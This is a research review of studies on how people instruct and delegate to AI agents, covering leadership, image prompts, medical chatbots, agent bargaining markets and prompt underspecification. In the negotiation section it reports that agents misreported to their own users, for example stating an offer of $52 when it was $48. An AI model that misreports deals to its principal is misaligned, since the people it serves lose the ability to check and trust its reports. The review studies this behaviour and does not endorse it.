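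If the ability resembles a social skill, people who are good at leading people should be good at leading AI agents. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested this with 249 leaders and a "hidden-profile" task, in which each member of a group has clues that the others lack and nobody can solve the puzzle alone. In one puzzle, the group had to identify a rare fish and the virus infecting it. One clue ruled out the Yellowfish because the fish had no yellow spotted scales. Another clue, that Greenfish migrate to find food, was true but irrelevant.

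Each team had a leader and three followers, who could exchange messages with the leader but not with each other. The leader had to get the clues from the followers before time ran out and then divide 100 percentage points among five possible answers. If the clues left two answers equally likely, the correct response was to put 50 on each.

Weidmann and colleagues had each leader lead six randomly assigned teams of people and six teams of GPT-4o agents. About half of the leaders started with the agents. A leader might get three strong followers once but is unlikely to get them six times, so if a leader's teams keep doing well, the leader is probably the reason. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the problems, and those one standard deviation below average solved 10 percent.

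The correlation between leaders' scores with people and with AI agents was 0.81. This figure includes a correction for measurement error. Noise in two tests makes the correlation between their scores lower than the correlation between the underlying abilities, and the usual remedy is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a perfectly consistent test has a reliability of 1. The observed correlation was 0.67, which implies an average reliability of about 0.83. After Weidmann and colleagues removed the influence of typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving such puzzles alone, the corrected correlation was 0.69 and the observed one 0.52. Leading people and leading these agents therefore have a lot in common besides being clever and typing fast.

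In both kinds of team, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but the number of words made no difference. In CollabSkill, by contrast, the number of messages was unrelated to the score. This may be because the two tasks require information to flow in opposite directions. A leader in the hidden-profile task needs facts that the followers have, and gets them by asking. Somebody delegating a task usually has facts that the agent needs, and can convey them all in one long message. The leader also works out the final answer, whereas in delegation the agent would normally do that. The experiment is good evidence that some social skills carry over to working with AI, but it doesn't show whether a good manager writes good instructions or notices a wrong merge in a customer database.

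Leaders who overrated their own performance were more willing to lead a team of AI agents (a correlation of 0.29). An organisation that lets volunteers lead its agents may therefore end up with a disproportionate number of overconfident leaders.

### How much of a better model's benefit depends on the prompt

None of these studies changes the prompt while keeping everything else the same. Jahani and colleagues come closer in two experiments with 3,750 people. In the first, run in December 2023, participants tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. Each had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth won a bonus of $8. Software scored each image by its similarity to the target. Jahani and colleagues randomly gave some participants DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model from 2022, and others its 2023 successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had.

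The participants with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies, by 0.19 standard deviations on average. Their prompts were also 24 percent longer, although nobody had told them that their model could handle more detail. To find out how much the prompts contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The images improved by 51 percent of the full difference between the two groups, and the prompts written for DALL-E 3 accounted for roughly the other half. These longer prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so people had adapted to what the new model could do and had not just become better at describing pictures.

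The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, used the same models but had no target. Participants designed a logo from a short brief. One brief was for a family brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about a quarter longer. This time, running the old prompts on the new model produced 93 percent of the improvement. Adapting the prompts added the other 7 percent, which could easily be chance.

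Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting the prompt matters much more when there is a fixed target. That makes sense, because a person copying a picture has to convey exactly what is in it, while many different logos would satisfy the brewery. But much of the contrast between 48 and 7 percent arises because they are shares of different totals. The better model improved the logos by 0.57 standard deviations, three times as much as the copies. The adapted prompts added about 0.09 standard deviations to the copies and 0.04 to the logos. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the prompts seem to have contributed about half as much in the logo task as in the copying task, rather than the seventh one would infer from the percentages.

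The scoring of the logos is also less certain. A language model made nearly 21 million comparisons between pairs of images. Jahani and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of pairs, but the judges disagreed with each other too often for their verdicts to serve as a standard. When people disagree this often about which logo is better, a real improvement from better prompts will be hard to detect.

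In both tasks, the better model improved the lowest results most. For the copies, similarity rose by about 0.022 at the very bottom of the range and 0.010 at the top. This fits the prediction from Jahani and colleagues' equations that better models narrow the gap between users. There was no sign that adapting the prompts widened it.

A third group of participants used DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, a simple form of compensation. Without telling participants, GPT-4 revised each prompt, typically adding detail, before it reached the image model. In the copying task, the rewriting removed 58 percent of the better model's benefit. GPT-4 received the participant's words but not the target picture, so any detail it added was a guess. It could add a sunset to a prompt that described a plain white background, and the participant had no way to find out why.

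For the logos, rewriting raised quality by 3.2 percent, but the margin of error runs from a 5.6 percent loss to a 12.1 percent gain, so it may have made no difference. An assistant that fills gaps with typical details does little harm when many results would be acceptable, but those details can replace what the person asked for when they want one particular result. The nursery owner's request for one catalogue per household is more like the picture, because the owner wants a particular result.

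These experiments compare groups, so they show how much prompts matter on average but give little evidence of how much individuals differ in ability. The generator also had no memory of earlier prompts, so participants couldn't correct it in conversation as they would with most assistants today.

### Where information gets lost

Participants in the copying task could see the target and still didn't fully convey it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in medicine, where a failure could be dangerous, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.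 Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios directly.

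On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 95 percent of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56 percent of cases, while people were right in about 43 percent, with or without a chatbot.

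The conversations show where the knowledge went. This table compares each model alone with the same model in conversation with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
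| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The share of cases with a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points on average between the full scenario and the end of the conversation. One reason is that people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message in 16 of them contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Other people asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest.

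Participants lost at least another 34 points between the conversation and their answer. The chatbot had named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of cases, but people wrote one down in only about one third. Choosing was hard because the chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34 percent of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions people listed, 39 percent were right, hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. In this report's terms, these participants lost more points to poor checking than to poor specification.

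The models were partly to blame. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Skill at writing prompts would not have protected the second person, though someone with medical knowledge might have rejected the advice. Some participants without such knowledge still steered the conversation away from a chatbot's mistakes.

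GPT-4o was also one of the models in Riedl and Weidmann's data, where people using it beat GPT-4o alone. The results probably differ because of what people had to do. A multiple-choice question includes all the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, and the user can copy it straight into the chat. In the medical scenarios, people had to decide which facts mattered and then judge the suggestions without a list to choose from. Most tasks that people delegate are more like the medical scenarios. The participants were only playing patients. Real patients might do better, because they feel their own symptoms and have more reason to take care, or worse, because nobody hands them a written summary.

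Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. The simulated patients got better results than the real people, and their results varied in different ways. They only weakly predicted which conversations with real people would go wrong. Developers who test an assistant on simulated users are therefore likely to overestimate how well it will serve the public.

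Newer models might lose less information by asking about missing symptoms and giving one well-supported suggestion instead of two or three doubtful ones. More medical knowledge alone would probably not be enough. With the full scenario, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions and Command R+ was the worst, but in conversation Command R+ named a relevant condition most often. The other experiments show a similar pattern. GPT-4o's 32-point lead over Llama-3.1-8B shrank to about six points when people used them. In CollabSkill, which used much newer models, Gemini CLI scored highest of the three agents tested alone but lowest of all five when working with people.

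Medical training helps people judge an AI's answer but doesn't fully protect them from being misled. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians on 16 dermatology questions each, without warning them that some of the AI's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate with the AI but also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

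Practice may also help, but these experiments were too short to show how much. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments on people working with AI and found that participants typically took part in a single session. In CollabSkill, workers who were more familiar with language models at the start tended to have higher estimated skill (a correlation of 0.30). That could mean practice makes people better at delegating, or that people who delegate well use AI more.

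## Experiments in which agents bargain from written instructions

The CollabSkill freelancers and the people given medical scenarios could correct a poor first message later in the conversation, so their results depended on everything they said. Bargaining experiments can isolate the effect of the first instruction, because a person writes it once and the agent then negotiates alone. The result is a price, so no one has to grade it.

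### A market in which everyone has the same goal

For *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. If the agents failed to agree, the seller had to trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer had to pay a dealer $22,000. Any price in between makes both sides better off, so a deal gives them $4,000 to divide. Each side's share is its surplus. At a price P,

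seller's surplus = P − 18,000

buyer's surplus = 22,000 − P

and without a deal both are zero. Every participant wrote instructions for both roles and earned a bonus equal to the average of their two surpluses divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents sold the car for $20,800 and bought it for $19,600 would have surpluses of $2,800 and $2,400, and a bonus of $2.60. Even splits would bring $2.00.

The bonus gives all participants the same goal, so a lower surplus is a worse result. In an ordinary sale, one person may accept a low price because they dislike haggling and another because they need the money quickly, so the price is a poor measure of how well they instructed an agent. The bonus also means participants don't have to decide what they want, so the experiment tests whether people can turn a goal they already know into instructions that achieve it.

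Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants for a "strategic playbook" that would work in a variety of situations, and showed them good and bad examples. According to Grigory Bronevetsky's notes on a talk that Imas gave about *Agentic Interactions* in January 2026, bad prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum price, and good ones described a negotiating strategy and the overall goals. Participants could also test their prompts in simulated negotiations without limit before submitting them. This help probably narrowed the differences between people. But unlimited testing also favors people who keep running simulations, so some of what looks like skill may be persistence.

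The agents' results still varied at least as much as those of people who bargained over the same car themselves. People most often split the surplus evenly. The agents' results also peaked at the even split, but they had another peak at zero, which is what both sides get when there is no deal. Rigid limits can easily prevent a deal. If one person's prompt forbids selling below $20,500 and another's forbids paying more than $19,500, their agents can't agree, even though any price between $18,000 and $22,000 would benefit both people.

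### What the percentages mean

Language models are partly random, so the same two prompts can produce different prices on different runs. Imas, Lee and Misra took as their null hypothesis that this randomness, rather than skill, explained the differences in results. To test it, they had each agent negotiate with many others. *Agentic Interactions* reports that the results depended on who designed the agent as much as on the information and code that the agents shared, and often more.

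People's measured demographics, personality and negotiating experience together explained 16.9 percent of the variation in outcomes. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41 between the results predicted from these characteristics and the actual results.

The text of the prompts explained 63 percent of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of 0.79. To use text in a statistical model, Imas, Lee and Misra turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, and a model with that many inputs can fit chance patterns in the data. The reliability of the 63 percent figure therefore depends on precautions against this, such as testing the predictions on prompts that the model has not seen.

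The two percentages overlap, so we can't add them. No agent knew its author's age, gender or personality, so these traits could affect the price only through the words the person wrote. Bronevetsky's notes on the *Agentic Interactions* talk give a third figure, 73 percent, for everything that depended on the individual. The remaining quarter or so would be the model's randomness and whatever else changed between negotiations.

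A person's prompt therefore predicts how well their agent will do much better than who they are does. But the embeddings don't show which features of a prompt made agents earn more, so the 63 percent figure can't be used to advise people on how to write one.

Imas, Lee and Misra use outcomes to infer machine fluency, which is how well a person's instructions serve that person's objective. Imas's slides for *Agentic Interactions* describe it as "predictable variation in outcomes". Because the bonus sets the objective, instructions that reliably earn a larger surplus serve it better. But skill at haggling, patience with the simulator and clear writing would all raise the surplus, and the surplus alone doesn't show which of them was responsible.

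One finding suggests that fluency involves more than skill at bargaining. Men and women got different results both when they bargained themselves and when their agents bargained for them, but the group that did better in one case did worse in the other. If an agent's results depended only on the bargaining skill of the person who wrote its instructions, the same group would have done better both times.

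Imas also reports that using better models made "not much of a difference".

### A market for snowboards and ping-pong balls

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests the opposite. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, let agents buy and sell belongings for them on the office's Slack messaging system. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the agent's system prompt, the instructions it receives before it starts work. Nobody could intervene after that, and one man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

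Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. This makes it possible to compare the two models on the same item. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

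Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. One had told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The table compares the estimated effect of such instructions with that of using the stronger model. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from Anthropic's estimates and p-values. They show which true effects are reasonably consistent with the data.

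| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Instructions to bargain hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 points (−0.2 to 13.5) | +5.2 points (−8 to 18) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 ($0.30 to $5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to $2.70) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to $4.50) |

The average item cost about $20, so Opus improved the price by around an eighth. Its users also completed about two more deals each. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effects, and Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more.

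The evidence for buyers is too weak to support that conclusion. The interval runs from a saving of $3.30 to an extra cost of $4.50, so a tough instruction might have saved buyers as much as the better model did, or it might have made them pay more. The result for sellers is more informative, because a gain as large as the one from Opus is at the very edge of the interval.

The sellers' result also depends on an adjustment for asking price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and most of the $6 difference disappears once the analysis accounts for that. The adjustment is right if these sellers happened to own more valuable things. But an asking price is also an instruction to the agent, so if some of them asked for more than other people would have for the same goods, and got it, the adjustment removes a real benefit of their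 instructions.

The agents did follow instructions about style. An employee called Rowan asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent kept up the act throughout. It also said in its advertisement seeking a bike that it had up to $100 to spend. A buyer who reveals their limit gives the seller a reason to hold out for more, and an experienced haggler might have thought to forbid the agent from doing so. Project Deal's analysis sorted people by aggressiveness, so it could not measure the value of a constraint like that.

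People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as Opus users did (4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but a test with 28 people could also miss a real preference. If 65 percent of people truly preferred their Opus results, the test would detect it only about 30 percent of the time.

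Still, owners could easily miss the losses. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku, and an owner who saw only the $35 would have no reason to think it was a bad price. Checking a negotiated price requires some idea of what another agent could have got, whereas a wrong merge in the nursery's database at least leaves two original records to compare.

### Tone and strategy

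In February 2025, a competition run from MIT tested many more prompts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes how people around the world wrote and refined instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. The competition was modelled on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which researchers submitted computer programs to play a game of cooperation and betrayal. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reports that participants could practise first by having their agent haggle over a used lamp.

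Warm agents did well, and cold or ruthless ones tended to do worse. Aggression had no clear benefit in Project Deal either. The warm agents' success doesn't prove that adding "be friendly" to a prompt would help, because participants chose their own tone and those who chose warmth may also have had better strategies. But ruthlessness can drive away a counterpart who would have accepted a reasonable offer.

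*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. In 1,049 games among fifteen agents, one agent held something and another tried to get it. Which agent held it explained about half of the variation in how much was transferred, while which agent asked for it explained about 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. Rewriting the requester's appeal made no meaningful difference.

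The requesters had little leverage because they couldn't offer evidence or binding promises, so better wording might achieve more in other settings. But the result suggests that an instruction about when to concede will affect the price more than one about how to talk. In the used-car market, people wrote both kinds of instruction, and each agent could always refuse. They could use a prompt to set an opening offer, how fast to concede and what to do if the other side stalled.

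### Why the two markets disagree

Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its finding is "somewhat in tension" with that of Imas, Lee and Misra. Much of the tension disappears because the two studies compared different things. The 63 percent covers everything in a prompt that affects the result. Project Deal measured one feature, whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining, and found no clear effect. Both findings would be correct if the result depended on the strategy in a prompt but not on its tone.

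Project Deal also never estimated how much its participants differed overall. To measure Opus's advantage in completed deals, Anthropic compared each person's results with Opus to the same person's results with Haiku. This isolates the model's effect well, but it removes the effect of anything that stayed the same about the person, including their instructions. A participant whose agent did badly in all four runs would have no influence on the estimate.

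The disagreement about models may have a similar explanation. When two agents divide a fixed sum, the seller's gain is the buyer's loss, so giving everybody a better agent can raise the average surplus only if fewer negotiations fail. Imas, Lee and Misra would therefore have seen little change if they upgraded both sides at once, whereas Project Deal put strong and weak agents in the same market. Its Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although some of that gap may reflect which goods they sold.

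With only 69 people, each marked as aggressive or not, even a fairly large effect of instructions could go undetected. These people were also volunteers from an AI company, who probably vary less in their skill with Claude than the general public does. If everyone in a study is fairly good at delegating, differences in skill can't explain much of the variation in results.

Price is also a worse measure of success among colleagues than in the used-car market, where selling at a low price would have counted as a failure. One participant asked his agent to be "nice and not a haggler" because he wanted to help others explore their hobbies. If that agent sold his things cheaply, it did what he wanted.

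The models may also have differed. *Agentic Interactions* was already public when Project Deal took place in December 2025, so the paper's agents may have used older models that responded more to the details of a prompt. Bronevetsky's notes include the prediction that agents trained to negotiate will respond more to what the principal wants and less to how the principal phrases it.

### Could the interview have evened things out?

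Project Deal may also have found little effect of instructions partly because nobody had to write a prompt. Claude interviewed participants about goods, prices and style, followed up on vague answers, and supplied the material for the system prompt. Someone who would have typed two careless lines may therefore have ended up with a brief similar to a careful colleague's. This is only a hypothesis, since Anthropic had no comparison group that wrote its own prompts.

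Some evidence suggests that talking to the agent before it starts can affect the result. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. In the baseline, the agent received a written description of the user's preferences and then bargained alone. In the other conditions, the agent had no such description and had to consult a user, played by a language model. The table gives the average change in payout from the baseline.

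| The user's part | Change in payout |
|---|---|
| Answers questions throughout and approves the deal | +13.7% |
| Takes part in an opening consultation, then leaves it to the agent | +7.0% |
| Gives only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |

An opening consultation produced about half the benefit of full involvement. The baseline agent already had the user's preferences in its prompt, so missing facts can't explain the gain. Pan and colleagues found that agents with an involved user generally made more aggressive opening offers, and that these offers were associated with higher payouts. The consultation may have changed how hard the agent bargained as well as the information it had.

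Involving users also brought a problem, because agents treated their own users badly in 14.3 percent of games, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. A user who approves a deal based on such a report isn't really checking it. And because one model played every user, the experiment provides no evidence on whether consultation helps unskilled people more than skilled ones, as the hypothesis requires.

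Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the follow-up to Project Deal, tested how much an agent learns from a short interview. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person and their agent then ranked ten books. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

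Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but a short chat leaves a lot unsaid. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. However, the researchers supplied these instructions, and telling an agent how to bargain doesn't tell it what the person wants. An agent that negotiates well but misunderstands its principal's taste will get an excellent price on a book the principal doesn't want.

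A short interview may reduce the differences between people while still leaving every agent without a full specification, as it did for the man with two snowboards.

How much the principal hands over is also a design choice. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) criticises earlier experiments, including the used-car market, for leaving such choices out. Its 243 participants each played three bargaining games, one with an AI adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate that could act for them. The quality of the instructions should matter most with the delegate, because it can't act on a preference nobody told it about. Someone with an adviser still makes the decisions, so they can apply a preference they forgot to mention.

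A direct test of the interview hypothesis would randomly assign people to write their own instructions or to have Claude interview them and draft the instructions. The used-car market would need one change, because its participants all have the same known goal, which leaves an interviewer few preferences to draw out. The researchers could give each participant a private list of what a lower price, an early delivery date and a longer warranty are worth to them, and score each deal against that list. Every agent should negotiate many times with the same set of opponents, so that luck averages out.

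If the hypothesis is right, people's average scores will vary less in the interviewed group than in the group that wrote their own prompts, mostly because the worst results improve. If the scores were roughly normally distributed and luck had averaged out, about 66 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the variance. The experiment would need more people if many deals failed and scored zero. Adding a third group, whom Claude interviews but who write their own instructions, would show whether the benefit comes from the questions or from Claude's drafting.

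## Tests that change what the prompt says

People who instruct the same agent differ in patience, subject knowledge and other ways besides what they type. To isolate the effect of the prompt, researchers can run tests without human users. They keep the task and model fixed, remove, spread out or reword part of the instruction, and measure how the result changes. If they repeat the test enough times to average out random variation, any remaining difference must come from the edit.

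### Requirements that models guess

Instructions are underspecified when they leave out a requirement that matters to the principal. To measure the harm this does, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task from published prompts, a language model's ideas about what could go wrong, and mistakes that models made in trial runs. Three people reviewed the lists and kept any requirement that at least one of them thought important. For example, the travel adviser had to warn about the weather.

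Each of the 60 requirements had a validator, an automatic check of whether a response met it. Some validators were short programs and others were language models, which agreed with human judges 95.6 percent of the time. In the main test, every prompt included ten of its task's 20 requirements, in rotation, so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. The validators checked all 20, which showed how often a model met a requirement that its prompt left out.

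Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of responses that met it by 22.6 points on average, and the largest drop was 93 points. In 41.1 percent of cases, though, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time, so there was almost nothing to gain by stating it. Without being told, models reliably met 70.7 percent of the requirements about format, such as putting a summary at the beginning, but only 22.9 percent of the conditional ones, which apply only in some circumstances. The nursery owner's rule about merging a record marked "no marketing" is a conditional requirement.

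Experienced prompt writers don't seem to know which requirements they can safely leave out. Models guessed 65.2 percent of the requirements from developers' published prompts, so the developers had put much of their effort into specifying what the models would have done anyway.

A model that correctly guesses what a prompt leaves out can also stop doing so when the company updates it. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to write text that a reader could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. Across all the updates, scores fell by more than 20 points for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the figure for stated ones. An update could therefore make someone who writes short prompts look like a worse delegator, even if their prompts stayed the same.

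Stating every requirement in the prompt also lowered performance. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0 percent of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 met each one 79.7 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, GPT-4o would satisfy all 19 in about 5 percent of its responses.

A few of the requirements conflict, since a product description that is easy to skim may break other rules about format. But GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples also fell by 81 points, with no obvious conflict to explain the drop. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to the models' limited capacity for following instructions, which makes them more likely to miss an item as the list grows. They also wrote a program that searched by trial and error for the best set of requirements to state. For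 Llama 3.3, it left out just over half of them. The resulting prompts were about half as long, yet the responses met 83.5 percent of all the requirements, up from 79.7 percent.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones can probably handle longer lists, and may have no trouble with the dozen or so requirements in the nursery owner's second instruction. Newer models are less likely to remove the uncertainty about guesses, because a model's guess depends on the defaults its developer trained into it, which the user doesn't control.

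### Giving the information in instalments

A person who leaves something out of a prompt can usually add it in a later message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works as well as saying everything at the start. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces they call shards. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, some of them melt, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be until he is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards give his speed, the target of 60 and the rate of melting.

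A language model played the user and revealed at most one shard of the instruction per message. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39 percent lower on average than when the models got the whole instruction at once. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models that received all the shards in one message kept 95.1 percent of their original performance.

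Laban and colleagues divide the drop into lost ability and lost reliability. For each instruction, they rank a model's ten scores, which run from 0 to 100, and define

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. When models received the instruction in pieces, aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable.

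The definitions exaggerate this contrast. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in nine runs out of ten when it gets the full instruction, and in three out of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its aptitude is 100 both times because its best runs still succeed. The whole loss therefore counts as unreliability, although most people would say the model had become worse at the problem.

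The gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points, so users can learn very little from one conversation about how well they explained themselves.

The models tended to give a complete answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then to build on that answer after the user had supplied the missing facts. Two further tests on four of the tasks show how much the earlier conversation hurts the models' performance. The table gives average scores.

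| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces together in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a last message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the bottom row than in the second row, although the last message in the bottom row contains the same facts as the single message in the second. The difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. A user who realized halfway through that the instruction was incomplete would therefore have done better to start a new conversation with the full instruction. In a separate test, both models became much less reliable even when the instruction was split into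 only two pieces.

The newest models tested here, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the size of the drop reflects older models. The drop may be smaller now, since the number of messages made no detectable difference in CollabSkill. However, its freelancers began with a full brief, which could also explain that result.

### Missing information or poor wording

In both of these studies, researchers decided what to leave out. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,749 prompts written by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a function's name and a few test cases, such as a grocery list and tax rate with the correct total, and had to describe in English what the function should do. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, wrote the program from the description, and the students saw which tests it failed. They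 could then revise the description or move on.

Only 29 percent of the students' first attempts succeeded. Counting later attempts, they solved about 58 percent of the problems they tried. Codex had solved all 48 problems when an expert described them. Most of the problems came from the kind of course that the students had passed, so they could presumably have written many of the programs themselves. Successful and unsuccessful first attempts had the same average length, 28.8 words.

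*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether vocabulary is to blame when students' prompts fail. Students and teachers often think so, because beginners write "go through" where a programmer would write "loop". The study made 65 kinds of word substitution in students' prompts, changing nothing else, and ran the altered prompts on two Llama 3.1 models. Replacing a beginner's term with the standard one did not reliably improve the results. Some wrong words did lower the success rate, such as calling a list a "set" or asking the program to "print" a result that it should return, because both words mean something else to a programmer.

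Lucchetti and colleagues studied missing information by listing the facts, or clues, that a description of each problem needed. For the grocery bill, one clue was that the total should have two decimal places. Students' final prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time when they contained all the clues and 40 percent when at least one was missing.

Students often failed to notice what was missing from their prompts. Some got into a loop where their edits kept producing the same wrong output. Three quarters of the edits in these loops only reworded the existing text. Students who got into a loop eventually solved the problem 30 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who didn't. Most of those who got out of a loop had added a fact or more detail.

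Lucchetti and colleagues' evidence on wording is stronger than their evidence on information, because they changed the wording but only observed which clues students had included. A student who understood the problem better may have written a prompt that was both more complete and clearer. The researchers also drew up the lists of clues partly from what successful prompts contained, so some connection with success was inevitable. But Yang and colleagues deliberately removed requirements and also found large losses. Together, the two studies suggest that missing information is a much more likely cause of failure than clumsy phrasing.

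The students had all the facts in the test cases but had to work out which facts Codex lacked. The nursery owner had the same difficulty, and a better vocabulary would not have solved it.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

These tests used models that wrote a single answer or chatted. Professional work involves files and more steps, and a stronger model might work out the missing details from the files. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts for their professional tasks to an average of 42 percent of the original length. The short versions left out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on them, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. Since several details were removed at once, the test can't show which omission did the most harm.

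*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each omission separately, using agents current in the autumn of 2026. It included a complete instruction for each of 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or transcribing a recording, and six weaker versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools and keeps track of its work), for a total of 20,160 runs.

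A program checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints, including any that had been removed from the instruction.

| What was missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
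| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the prompt left out the goal or necessary context, agents usually failed to finish, which the principal would notice. Without the constraints, they finished just as often as when the constraints were included, but broke the unstated rules in 95 percent of runs. A principal who looked only at the finished work would have no reason to suspect these violations.

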